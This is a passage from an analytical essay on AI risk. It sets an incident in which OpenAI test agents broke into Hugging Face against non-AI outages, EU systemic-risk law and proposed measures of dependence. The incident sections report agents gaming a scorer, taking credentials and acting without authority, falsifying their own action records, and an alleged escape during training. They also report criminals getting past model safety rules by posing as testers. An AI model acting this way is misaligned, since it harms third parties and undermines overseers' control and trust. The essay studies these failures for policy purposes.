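| 10–13 July | Found Hugging Face users' login keys in a public dataset and broke into the company's systems | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down, probably on or soon after 13 July |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19–21 July | Took control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters | OpenAI responded to an alert, connected its agents to the intrusion, and told the public |

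Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, they estimate that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most about 6 per cent used the board, but about 700 of those that did, more than half, went on to attack Hugging Face.

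The agents on the board had mostly received tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed during the incident. If agents had been equally likely to discuss any task, the figure would have been 22 per cent.

Many agents had already worked out the hidden text by a shortcut. But some had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had found the text in the intended way. They looked for a way to fool the scorer, and that search led to the attack. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the attack could not have raised their scores.

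Investigators differ on the motive. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's view that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked. The difference matters because an agent that studies the scorer is closer to the hidden misbehaviour Carlsmith fears than one that copies an answer. The agents also researched how to alter the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent of the records the researchers examined contained small falsifications.

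These findings have limits. The three researchers relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to go through records too long for people to read. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove confidential information, although the researchers say they noted wherever it withheld something important to their conclusions. They also write that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of their wording.

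### Detection, repair and pauses

The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign that they tampered with public models and datasets. The company later found that the agents had opened five customers' datasets, all apparently connected with security tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

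Hugging Face found the intrusion with the help of AI, and its response shows both dependence on commercial AI models and a way out of it. Staff first asked leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then ran a freely downloadable model on their own computers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. A company without such a fallback would have had to work by hand while the intruders moved at machine speed. SANS's *SEC536*, a description of a security training course, adds that Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure because it could not tell stray test code from malicious software.

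OpenAI connected its agents to the Hugging Face break-in nine days after they first got in. After an alert about its own systems on 19 July, staff found Hugging Face login keys among files the agents had stored elsewhere. By 23 July OpenAI had shut down work involving the family of research models responsible, and two days later it stopped all training and use of the main one. It also paused one kind of training for models it intended to release. When it published its reports on 26 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold.

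OpenAI also changed its rules so that staff should now pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. IBTimes UK reports that California alleges another agent escaped during training on 20 September, after the company had strengthened its security, and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before people intervened.

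### Agents acting outside their authority

The intrusion supports several parts of the sudden-catastrophe account. Nobody told the agents to attack another company. They collected login keys and administrator rights, some of which had no direct use in their own tasks, as the instrumental convergence thesis would predict. Several wrote that the attack was probably unauthorised and then joined it. One agent stopped because it did not want to harm real infrastructure, but after another posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it carried on as though someone in charge had approved. Astra sometimes made a similar mistake in the simulated tests described earlier. When OpenAI repaired the package service and cleared the board, agents built another board within days.

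Carlsmith expected warning shots before any failure large enough to threaten humanity, and OpenAI uses the same phrase for this incident. OpenAI also says the agents could not have gone as far individually as they did together. A company that safety-tests agents one at a time would therefore learn little about what 700 of them might do.

But the agents' goal was to pass a test. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Many of the attacking agents stopped on 12 July when their runs ended, and the published accounts do not describe them trying to keep themselves running. Some agents called the attack unethical and left, and a few took destructive action to stop others from moving private data.

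Hugging Face chief executive Clément Delangue still considers the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI close to zero, according to Exame. Christiano's comparison of the attack with a takeover attempt suggests a higher risk. Both are judging what goals later agents might have, and an incident whose agents were pursuing a good test score is poor evidence about that.

### The company and its shared systems

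Others blame OpenAI more than its agents. In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company, saying the attack was the "predictable result" of a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* also quotes OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has tested the allegations. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in how the company monitored its agents and to warnings it missed.

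OpenAI's own evidence supports much of this criticism. The company already had programs that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but had not run them on these tests. It says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI has since improved its monitoring with hindsight. Detection alone would not have been enough. On 27 June staff responded to an alert, found that agents were using the package service as a message board, and let the test continue.

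The layout of the system also helped the agents. Their sandboxes were separate but shared one package service and one set of login details, so a single flaw opened a way out of many sandboxes at once. The farms in the first section's valley were similarly exposed because they all relied on the same advice. Hugging Face was also a shared hub, and agents with different tasks looked there because they reasoned that it might store material for all of them. A hidden change to a popular model could have reached many users, but nothing like that happened. Hugging Face's role as a hub therefore explains the agents' choice of target better than it explains the damage they did.

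Two comparisons suggest that neither reading is enough alone. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, were in the same tests with the same weak controls, and a few of them copied private data from Hugging Face. But an unreleased research model did most of the damage. It was similar in scale to Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. This suggests that the model mattered, although OpenAI's reports do not give the number of agents running each model. The second comparison suggests that the setting mattered too. When OpenAI later tested how readily a model would attack infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks, the rate fell more than a hundredfold once the model ran with the software and instructions of OpenAI's normal product.

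A hundredfold fall can still leave many attacks if agents do enough tasks, as in the earlier calculation for Astra. Whether the fall is reassuring depends on how much harm each attack could do, and the two accounts disagree about that.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first saw the incident as mainly a security problem, but later concluded that models had used misaligned strategies on hard tasks. During training, OpenAI had rewarded some forms of the cheating that led to the attack. A company can therefore produce a misaligned agent through the ordinary pressure to build a persistent one.

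### Three failures without a hostile machine

The slow-degradation account is mainly about dependence, and the best-documented failures of dependence do not involve AI agents.

On 6 May 2010 American share prices, already down about 4 per cent that day, fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes. An investigation by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission traced the fall to a program that was selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. Each minute it tried to sell an amount equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast automated traders bought some of these contracts and traded them back and forth, which increased the volume and so made the program sell faster. It finished in 20 minutes, although an earlier sale of similar size had taken more than five hours.

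An automatic five-second pause in futures trading stopped the cycle, and by about three o'clock most shares were back near their earlier prices. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from normal. Someone whose automatic order sold $40 shares at $15 therefore got the shares back, but someone who sold at $20 was left with the loss, even though the market as a whole had recovered within half an hour.

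The crash can also support the other reading. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with placing large orders he meant to cancel, to move prices. He pleaded guilty the following year. How much he contributed to the crash remains disputed, but a market full of programs that copy one another's reactions gives someone like him more opportunities. None of this requires AI. Some traders may have used statistical learning, but simple rules are enough to produce the cycle the regulators describe.

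On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update. It supplied 20 pieces of information to a program designed to read 21, and the mismatch crashed Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike sells products that use AI, but no AI model caused this fault. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had disabled about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. These were less than 1 per cent of all Windows computers, but many were used by airlines, hospitals and banks.

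Withdrawing the update did not restart the machines, and in many cases a technician had to repair each one directly. If each repair took 15 minutes, the work would total more than two million hours. CrowdStrike reported that over 97 per cent of its Windows customers' systems were back within a week. Recovery varied between companies hit by the same fault. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, far more than its main rivals. Delta blamed CrowdStrike, while CrowdStrike and Microsoft suggested that the airline's own systems and decisions had slowed its recovery.

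The third failure began late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, in Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia, which host websites and services for other companies. Two copies of an automatic program that kept track of a database's internet address got out of step. One deleted information that the other had put into use, so other systems could no longer find the database. Engineers fixed the address by hand in under three hours. But by then the system that manages Amazon's servers had such a backlog that tasks expired before it could finish them and went back into the queue. Engineers had to limit new work and restart machines before it could catch up, and full recovery took about 15 hours. This is hysteresis on a small scale, since removing the original fault did not restore the system. Downdetector, which collects reports of faults, counted over 17 million complaints about more than 3,500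 companies. Amazon's explanation involves ordinary automation and no AI.

These failures show that a small fault can spread through a shared supplier and take far longer to repair than to diagnose. They are weak evidence about AI, since they don't show that AI will fail in the same way or more often. They also don't show that resilience had declined before each event. A decline might appear as slower recovery over a series of similar failures, but each of these is a single case.

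Past incidents may also make dependence on AI look easier to survive than it will be. CrowdStrike's customers got their old systems back because technicians still knew how to repair Windows. Withdrawing an update cannot restore the judgement of an agronomist who left ten years ago. But AI can speed up repair, as it did for Hugging Face, so greater use of it could shorten some failures.

### AI agents in bank accounts

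American banks became the next test case in October 2026. *Breaking news* (Marcus, 2026) described an Axios report as showing that banks were "taking hits" from AI agents. A day later, *US banks have detected unvetted AI agents accessing customer bank accounts* (Hale, 2026) reported the same discovery more cautiously. An unvetted agent may be a criminal's tool, or it may be an assistant to which a customer has given a password.

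Scripps News' *Interactive* reports that Jonathan Gould, who heads the federal office that supervises national banks, confirmed that banks have spent months building AI defences against rogue agents. It also quotes a security analyst, Jake Williams, on how an agent can go wrong without being hacked, by doing its assigned task in a way its developer didn't foresee. This resembles the Hugging Face case on a domestic scale. But neither Gould's statement nor Hale's report confirms that agents have stolen money, so calling these events attacks goes beyond the evidence.

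Someone who holds the slow account would focus on customers giving their passwords to assistants. Each customer who does this may save an hour a month and can change the password later. But if most customers do it, a bank may end up receiving most of its instructions from a few companies' software, and one faulty update could then send wrong payments from millions of accounts. No public evidence suggests that banking has reached this stage.

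In another case that month, the culprits were human. A security startup, Straiker, said that a criminal group called CyberCartel had used AI agents against more than 400 financial organisations in Latin America. Business Today's *AI agents powered by Claude, Grok, Kimi allegedly target 400 banks* stresses that these were targets, not confirmed break-ins, and that nobody has independently verified all of Straiker's claims. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *CyberCartel hacking gang used Claude and Grok AI agents to automate attacks* makes the much stronger claim that the criminals stole data from over 400 institutions. Anthropic cut off the group's access to Claude. The criminals reportedly got round the models' safety rules by posing as authorised security testers, so the agents were doing what a user wanted. If Straiker is right, the case shows that AI makes crime faster and cheaper, which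 is not central to either account of AI risk.

### What incident records miss

The table compares the cases, leaving out CyberCartel because its victims are unconfirmed.

| Case | Source | Speed | Spread | Who bore the harm | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market crash, May 2010 | Trading programs reacting to one another, perhaps with help from a manipulator | Minutes | American share and futures markets | Investors who sold near the bottom | About 20 minutes for most prices |
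| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | A faulty update, no AI | 78 minutes until withdrawal | 8.5 million computers worldwide | Travellers, patients and businesses | Over 97% of systems within a week |
| Amazon, October 2025 | Faulty automation, no AI | Minutes | More than 3,500 companies | Those companies and their customers | About 15 hours |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | AI agents in a weakly guarded test | Two months of build-up, then a few days | Hugging Face, OpenAI and users' accounts on other services | Mainly Hugging Face | Intrusion over within days, OpenAI's research still limited in late August |
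| Agents in bank accounts, October 2026 | Not established | Unknown | Several American banks | No confirmed losses | Unknown |

Every well-documented row describes something that began on a particular day, partly because of how people keep records. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, defines an incident as an event in which an AI system is implicated in alleged harm or near harm, so a harm that nobody can date is hard to enter.

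Suppose the valley's advice service fails for a day and costs farmers $2 million. A journalist writes about it, and the database gains an entry. Suppose the same service's fertiliser advice costs 50,000 smallholders $90 each a year, or $67.5 million in total over 15 years. No individual farmer can tell the loss from a poor season, so the database has no entry for it. Anyone who added up the recorded losses would conclude that all the harm came from sudden failures.

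Records also miss sudden events. According to IBTimes UK, California says in its complaint that OpenAI publicly reported 27 cases of losing control of agents but told investigators about more than 80. Not all of those cases were successful attacks, but if OpenAI published them all, the public count would roughly triple without any change in how its agents behaved. A rising number of incidents may therefore mean only that reporting has improved. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such cases systematically and investigate the worst ones, preferably with independent researchers. Such a log might still miss an agent that successfully falsified its own record.

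Errors in published descriptions can also lead researchers to misclassify a case. The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI "released" the experimental model involved in the attack, although the model was never available to the public. A researcher who relied on that statement would classify a failure of internal testing as a failure of a product in use.

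Incident databases are even less able to test the sudden-catastrophe account. They include only events that left people able to record them, so a long list of recoverable incidents cannot show that an unrecoverable one is impossible. Even a well-recorded event can obscure the gradual process behind it. An entry for the CrowdStrike failure would be dated 19 July 2024, but the affected airlines and hospitals had chosen the same supplier one by one over many years, and none of those choices would have looked like an incident.

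## What is measured now and what would tell the accounts apart

A slow harm is easier to notice if someone is required to look for it every year. Two European Union laws require companies to look for systemic risk, but each defines the term differently.

### Systemic risk in two European laws

General-purpose AI models can do many kinds of task, and other companies build them into their products. The EU AI Act classes a risk from such a model as systemic only if the risk meets three conditions. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must significantly affect the EU market, through the model's reach or through harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. And it must be able to spread at scale from the model into the products that depend on it. Regulators presume that a model has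 high-impact capabilities if its developer used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations to train it.

Developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following a code of practice from July 2025. According to CSET, the think tank that published Lohn's brief, developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also identify any other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act's *Recital 110*, an explanatory passage, mentions disruption of critical sectors and damage to democratic processes, so some slow harms could qualify as systemic risks.

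The Digital Services Act, which applies to online platforms and search engines, does not define systemic risk but lists four areas that the largest services must examine. The European Commission added ChatGPT to these services on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, put its search users at 159.1 million, about three and a half times the threshold for designation. OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the risks, pay for independent audits and give outsiders access to some data. It has until January 2027 to comply, according to Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*.

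| | AI Act and its code | Digital Services Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must look for systemic risk | Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |
| What they must always examine | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | Illegal content; fundamental rights; public debate, elections and public security; gender-based violence, public health, minors and well-being |
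| How the harm spreads | From a model into products that use it | Among the users of a service |

The four risks in the code mostly belong to the sudden-catastrophe account, while the Digital Services Act is closer to the slow-degradation account. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) argues that the Digital Services Act, though older, identifies systemic risk better. Kasirzadeh also proposed the accumulative hypothesis, so her preference is unsurprising, but the argument rests on the wording of the laws.

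They object mainly to the condition that a risk must be specific to the most advanced models. They think regulators will count a risk as systemic only if those models make it significantly worse than older ones do. Suppose an older model wrongly rejects 1,000 in every million benefit claims, and the newest model wrongly rejects 990. If governments process 100 million claims with either model, about 100,000 people lose money they are owed, but the risk is not specific to the newest model. Now suppose the newest model raises an amateur's chance of making a dangerous pathogen from one in a million to ten in a million. That risk is specific to the newest model, so it counts as systemic. The condition can therefore exclude large, familiar dangers while including new ones.

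Under this condition, an older model's risks may also stop counting as systemic when a better model comes out, because the older one may no longer be among the most advanced, even though just as many hospitals and offices use it. Hacker and colleagues accept that lawmakers may have good reasons to regulate only a few developers, such as sparing small companies the cost. They want the law to state that limit separately, so that nobody concludes that other models pose no systemic risk.

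The Digital Services Act does not define systemic risk, so the term's meaning depends partly on political pressure and on negotiation with the platforms. Companies also write their own risk assessments. *From First to Second Iteration*, a review by the European civil society groups Liberties and EPD, found no substantive progress in what platforms reported about public debate and elections between the first round of reports and the second, published in November 2025. This suggests that requiring annual reports does not guarantee that anyone learns from them.

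Both laws would miss the valley's advice service. Its developer would probably need far less computing power than the AI Act's threshold, and even if every farmer in the EU subscribed, the service would have far fewer than 45 million users. It is also neither a search engine nor a platform for users' posts. Other legal duties might apply to it, but probably not the duty to look for systemic risk.

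Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, when a model is part of a very large platform that manages its risks under the Digital Services Act, regulators should presume that the platform has also met the corresponding AI Act duties, unless significant risks emerge that the Digital Services Act does not cover. Hacker and colleagues think this presumption works only if assessors study the model and the platform together. Suppose one in 100,000 of a chatbot's answers about health is dangerous. A test of 1,000 answers has a 99 per cent chance of finding no dangerous ones. But if 159.1 million people each ask one health question a month, about 1,600 of them get a dangerous answer.

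### Company thresholds and research plans

AI companies also promise, in their safety policies, to take precautions once a model reaches a certain level of danger. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) cites policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the commitments that make release decisions depend on risk assessments. A threshold in such a policy is often a result on a test of what the model can do. For example, a developer might decide that a model that substantially helps criminals carry out cyberattacks is too dangerous to release without further safeguards.

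*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* examines six risks. It includes three because leading developers typically test for them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; and sudden loss of control. The others are gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. The paper adds that risk management is less mature after a model leaves its developer, when most slow harm would occur.

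Capability tests suit the sudden account because its danger lies in what a model can do. They can miss dependence, which can grow even when a model's abilities stay the same. If a valley with ten agronomists loses one every 18 months, it will have none after 15 years, yet the advice service could pass the same capability test every year. A threshold for dependence could work like a company's threshold for cyberattacks. People in the valley might decide, for instance, that when only three agronomists remain, they will train another before renewing the subscription to the service.

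Part of this gap is easy to miss because safety researchers define "loss of control" broadly but measure it narrowly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as quoted in Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), defines it as any scenario in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Song and colleagues explicitly include cases in which people passively give up control. But to assess the risk, they would measure a system's ability to evade oversight, persuade people, acquire money and computing power, hack, and do AI research. These measurements could miss a passive loss of control, since a system with none of these abilities could still run a ministry whose staff have forgotten how to do the work.

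The Singapore Consensus came out of an April 2025 conference where more than 100 participants from 11 countries discussed priorities for safety research. In its one-paragraph section on societal resilience, Song and colleagues warn that disruption from AI may come as many harms rippling through society rather than one distinct event. They call for research on protecting economic, biological and information systems, on how institutions could adapt to autonomous AI, and on how to coordinate after accidents.

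The discussion is brief partly because the document covers technical research and leaves out policy. Elsewhere, Song and colleagues recommend field studies of AI's effects on jobs, inequality, market concentration, mental health and education. They also note that insurers' methods work well for harms with a price but can miss harms that arise when several risks interact. But their paragraph on resilience is about withstanding disruption and misuse that involve AI, while the slow account is at least as much about whether people could manage if the AI were gone.

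### Harms that nobody has to measure

None of these laws and policies requires regular measurement of how well an institution works without its AI. The Digital Services Act comes closest to addressing some slow harms, since it covers behavioural addiction and effects on mental health. But a company can assess how its product affects users today without asking what those users could do if the product shut down.

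Shared dependence is another gap, because each developer assesses its own model and each platform its own service. Neither has to find out whether most hospitals in a region rely on the same model or service. Hacker and colleagues describe two forms of this danger: a single model underlies hundreds of products and its faults appear in all of them, or different companies train separate models on similar data and the models fail in similar ways. A regulator could detect the first form by counting suppliers, but not the second.

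The human share in decisions has no official measure either. Moon and Boudreaux propose counting the humans in decisive coalitions, but acknowledge that there are no widely accepted metrics for the erosion of human decision-making. They also propose that organisations regularly test whether they could take decisions back from AI, which would require keeping the expertise, institutional memory and forums for deliberation.

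Finally, harm that builds up in the same people is as hard to see in an annual report as it was in Anthropic's chat data, because the share of users affected each year does not show whether they are the same people.

### Remedies that serve both accounts and remedies that conflict

The two accounts agree most on the policy of resilience. People who can manage without AI are safer when an AI service fails, and they can more easily switch off a dangerous one. As Gruetzemacher argues, resilient supplies of food, medicine and power would make an emergency shutdown bearable, so officials would be more willing to order one.

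Some resilience measures are worth paying for only if their benefits under both accounts are counted. Suppose keeping a team of agronomists on call costs the valley $400,000 a year. Once in ten years the advice service has an ordinary failure, and the team reduces the loss by $3 million, or $300,000 a year. Once in a century the authorities have to shut down most AI systems because some of them are dangerous, and the team saves $30 million, or another $300,000 a year. A planner who considers only one kind of event will reject the team as too expensive, but one who considers both will value it at $600,000 a year.

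Incident records also help with both kinds of risk. Song and colleagues point out that rival aircraft manufacturers share accident data, and suggest that AI companies and countries could do the same. A shared log would show whether agents are overstepping their authority more often and whether the same supplier keeps appearing in unrelated failures.

The two accounts favour different numbers of AI developers. Suppose each developer has a 1 per cent chance a year of a serious failure, independent of the others. If one developer serves a whole country, the chance that everyone loses the service is 1 per cent a year. With five developers of equal size, the chance that all of them fail in the same year is one in 10 billion, but the chance that at least one fails is 4.9 per cent. Five developers are therefore much safer if a failure means an interruption, but almost five times as dangerous if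 it means an agent that escapes and seizes power. A country could reduce this conflict by allowing many companies to run ordinary systems while strictly supervising the few that train the most capable ones.

Releasing models openly causes a similar conflict. Hugging Face's staff could analyse the attack on their company quickly because they could use a freely downloadable model when commercial ones refused. Such models also help criminals, and nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied. Song and colleagues note that even methods for testing dangerous abilities can be sensitive, because some bring out abilities that a system would not otherwise show.

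Supervision by AI may be the hardest case. Ashby's law, a principle from cybernetics, holds that a controller must generally be at least as complex as what it controls. As AI systems become faster and more capable, human supervisors will therefore need AI to help them, and Song and colleagues discuss several ways to provide it. This help is progress on the sudden account, but on the slow account it makes supervision one more task that people may forget how to do. A company could meet both concerns by having people regularly check a random sample of cases without AI, though this would slow the work somewhat.

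The accounts also differ on where to intervene. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* places most precautions against a sudden loss of control before release, such as halting development as models approach dangerous levels of automated research. It places most precautions against a gradual loss of control after release, in workplaces and public services. The two sets of measures are compatible, but different officials would be responsible for them, since an agency that tests models has little say over how a hospital trains its nurses.

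### Observations that could tell the accounts apart

Policymakers who act early may waste effort on a risk that never materialises, but if they wait for clear evidence, it may be too late. The International AI Safety Report calls this an evidence dilemma. One way to ease it is to decide in advance which observations would matter. The table lists six such observations, with the results that would raise each account's share of the total risk.

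| What to observe | Raises the slow account's share | Raises the sudden account's share | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated drills in running a service without AI | Staff do worse each year, most of all where they have relied on AI longest | Staff cope well, but AI systems work around attempts to switch them off | Drills retrain staff, and managers may choose quiet days |
| Recovery time after outages | Similar faults take longer to repair as reliance grows | Recovery from ordinary faults stays quick but stalls when an agent interferes | Outages differ in size, and AI speeds up repairs |
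| Errors shared across institutions | Institutions make the same mistakes about the same people | Shared errors repeatedly give AI systems more access or less oversight | Some cases are hard for everyone |
| Human share in decisions | It falls steadily, and people fail when they try to take decisions back | AI systems acquire authority that nobody gave them | People may approve decisions without reading them |
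| Unauthorised action as models grow more capable | It becomes rare once developers fix faulty tasks and weak controls | It persists after those repairs, or agents hide it better | Models may recognise tests, and stronger ones finish what weaker ones only attempt |
| Correction after warning incidents | Known faults recur because repairing them is slow or costly | Companies repair known faults promptly, but agents find new ways round the repairs | Better reporting makes the record look worse |

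Drills are the most informative of these for the slow account, because researchers can choose the date, the task and the comparison group. But they need to be large. The Polish endoscopists' detection rate fell from 28 to 22 per cent, and a drill with 100 patients in each round would detect a real fall of that size only about one time in six. A reliable test would need around 800 in each round. Regular drills may also prevent the skill loss they are meant to measure, since staff who practise without AI keep their skills. To account for this, researchers could test some sites every year and others only at the start and the end. If staff at the rarely tested sites do much worse by the end, dependence is probably eroding their skills, and regular drills are an inexpensive remedy.

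Good results in drills would lower the risk from slow degradation, so misaligned agents would account for a larger share of a smaller total risk. They would not directly support the sudden account. A drill tests an agent's conduct only if staff also try to switch the agent off, and even then an agent with hidden aims might cooperate if it recognised the exercise.

Recovery times can be compared fairly only if the outages are similar or the measure allows for their size. Suppose an outage disables 1,000 services and 370 are still down four hours later. Some years later, another disables 3,000, and 1,110 are still down after eight hours. Both times, 63 per cent of the services have been restored, but the second outage took twice as long to reach that point, so recovery was half as fast even allowing for size. In the pasture model, slower recovery was a sign that a threshold was near. But a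 large outage may also take longer because there are too few technicians, and recovery may stay fast because AI does the repairs. Researchers would therefore need to record who did the repairs as well as how long they took.

Shared errors are easier to measure. Suppose five banks each wrongly reject 10 per cent of suitable applicants. If their errors are independent, all five will reject the same 10 applicants in a million. If they all use the same model and data, all five will reject the same 100,000. But a figure between the two can arise without AI. If a tenth of suitable applicants have sparse financial records, and every bank wrongly rejects 60 per cent of them, all five banks will reject about 7,800 in a million even if human staff decide every case separately. It is therefore useful to compare the figure with how often the banks' errors coincided before they adopted AI.

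This observation is also weaker evidence about which account is right than the others are. Agents that share a flaw might all misbehave at once, so correlated errors are worrying on the sudden account too. The direction of the errors would help to separate the two accounts. One would expect similar data to produce mistakes about people with sparse records. If monitoring systems at different companies all failed to report the same kind of forbidden action, misaligned agents would be a more plausible explanation, although similar training could also produce that pattern.

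Counting human decision-makers can mislead because people can sign off on a decision without judging it. Suppose people approve every decision at two agencies, and an auditor secretly adds 20 wrong recommendations at each. Staff at the first agency catch 18 and staff at the second catch two. Both agencies would record a human share of 100 per cent, but only the first still has people who decide. The auditor could repeat the test every year and also ask staff to handle a week's cases without AI. This would show whether staff choose to delegate or no longer have a choice, which figures on AI use cannot show.

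A model may complete more unauthorised attacks because it is more skilled, not because it is more willing to attack. Suppose a weaker and a stronger model each attempt a forbidden attack in 30 per cent of tests. If the weaker model succeeds in a fifth of its attempts and the stronger one in 95 per cent, they complete attacks in 6 and 28.5 per cent of tests. These invented figures are close to the ones AISI reported for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, so a difference in skill could in principle account for most of that gap. Testers should therefore count attempts as well as successes. Greater skill with the same willingness would still be dangerous, but it would call for tighter limits on what agents can reach, whereas greater willingness would suggest that training is making models worse.

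Another test is whether repairs work. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on impossible tasks, and OpenAI had rewarded some of the cheating that led to the attack. If unauthorised action nearly disappears when developers remove such tasks and rewards, careless engineering explains most of it. If it continues, or if agents merely stop mentioning it in their written reasoning, the sudden-catastrophe account becomes more plausible. Because a well-hidden attempt and no attempt look the same in a log, investigators would need evidence that the agent cannot alter, such as records kept by the system it tried to enter.

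How companies respond to warnings matters on both accounts, because warning shots are one of Carlsmith's reasons for hope and learning from experience is central to adaptive governance. The total number of incidents is a poor measure of that response. If a company reports 10 incidents one year and 30 the next, the rise may only reflect better reporting. If six incidents in each year had a cause the company already knew about, the share of repeated failures fell from 60 to 20 per cent. OpenAI changed its rules on severe alerts after the Hugging Face attack, yet California alleges that a later training run continued for two hours after the company had detected a problem. One case cannot establish a trend, and repeated failures would raise the risk on both accounts. They would be evidence for the slow account only to the extent that ordinary pressures, such as cost and deadlines, prevented a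 repair that would have worked.

### How far an observation should change a belief

Bayes' rule calculates how much an observation should change someone's confidence. It multiplies the odds between two claims by the ratio of how likely the observation is under each. All the numbers that follow are invented.

Suppose a person starts with even odds between the two accounts, as though exactly one of them were true. On the sudden account there is a 2 per cent chance of disaster every year. On the slow account there is no chance of a disaster in the next five years, because the damage takes longer to build up. Five years pass without one. The sudden account gave that a probability of 0.98<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.904, and the slow account gave it a probability of 1. The person's confidence in the slow account should now be

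0.5 × 1 / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.904) = 52.5 per cent

Five years without a catastrophe have hardly changed the probabilities. At that rate it would take about 54 such years to reach 75 per cent, so neither side should make much of the lack of a catastrophe so far.

A more specific observation can do far more. Suppose that declining results in drills have a 60 per cent chance of appearing if the slow account is true and a 20 per cent chance if the sudden account is true. Seeing them once moves the person from even odds to

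0.5 × 0.6 / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 75 per cent

Confounding weakens this evidence. Suppose half of all hospitals have cut their staff, and these cuts always produce declining results whether or not AI has eroded anyone's skills. If the researchers don't know which hospitals made cuts, the chance of seeing a decline is 80 per cent on the slow account and 60 per cent on the sudden one. A decline then raises the person's confidence in the slow account only to about 57 per cent. Finding out which hospitals had cut staff could restore most of the drill's value as evidence.

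Repeating a drill adds much evidence only if the results are independent. If three independent drills each gave a result three times as likely under the slow account as under the sudden one, even odds would rise to 27 to 1 in favour of the slow account, or about 96 per cent. If all three took place in hospitals of one chain with the same managers and software, they might provide little more evidence than a single drill.

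A deeper fault is that the calculation treats the accounts as mutually exclusive. Misaligned agents could be dangerous in a world where people are also losing skills. A better calculation starts with a 25 per cent probability for each of four possibilities (slow degradation only, sudden catastrophe only, both, or neither) and keeps the same figures for the quiet years and the drills.

| Which danger is real | At the start | After five quiet years | After one declining drill instead |
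|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25% | 26.3% | 12.5% |
| Only slow degradation | 25% | 26.3% | 37.5% |
| Only sudden catastrophe | 25% | 23.7% | 12.5% |
| Both | 25% | 23.7% | 37.5% |

Adding the rows in which slow degradation is real gives it a probability of 50 per cent at the start and 75 per cent after the declining drill. The probability that sudden catastrophe is a real danger stays at 50 per cent after the drill. The earlier calculation lowered it to 25 per cent only because it assumed that the accounts exclude each other. In the new calculation, the quiet years leave the starting probability of slow degradation at 50 per cent and lower that of sudden catastrophe slightly, to 47.5 per cent.

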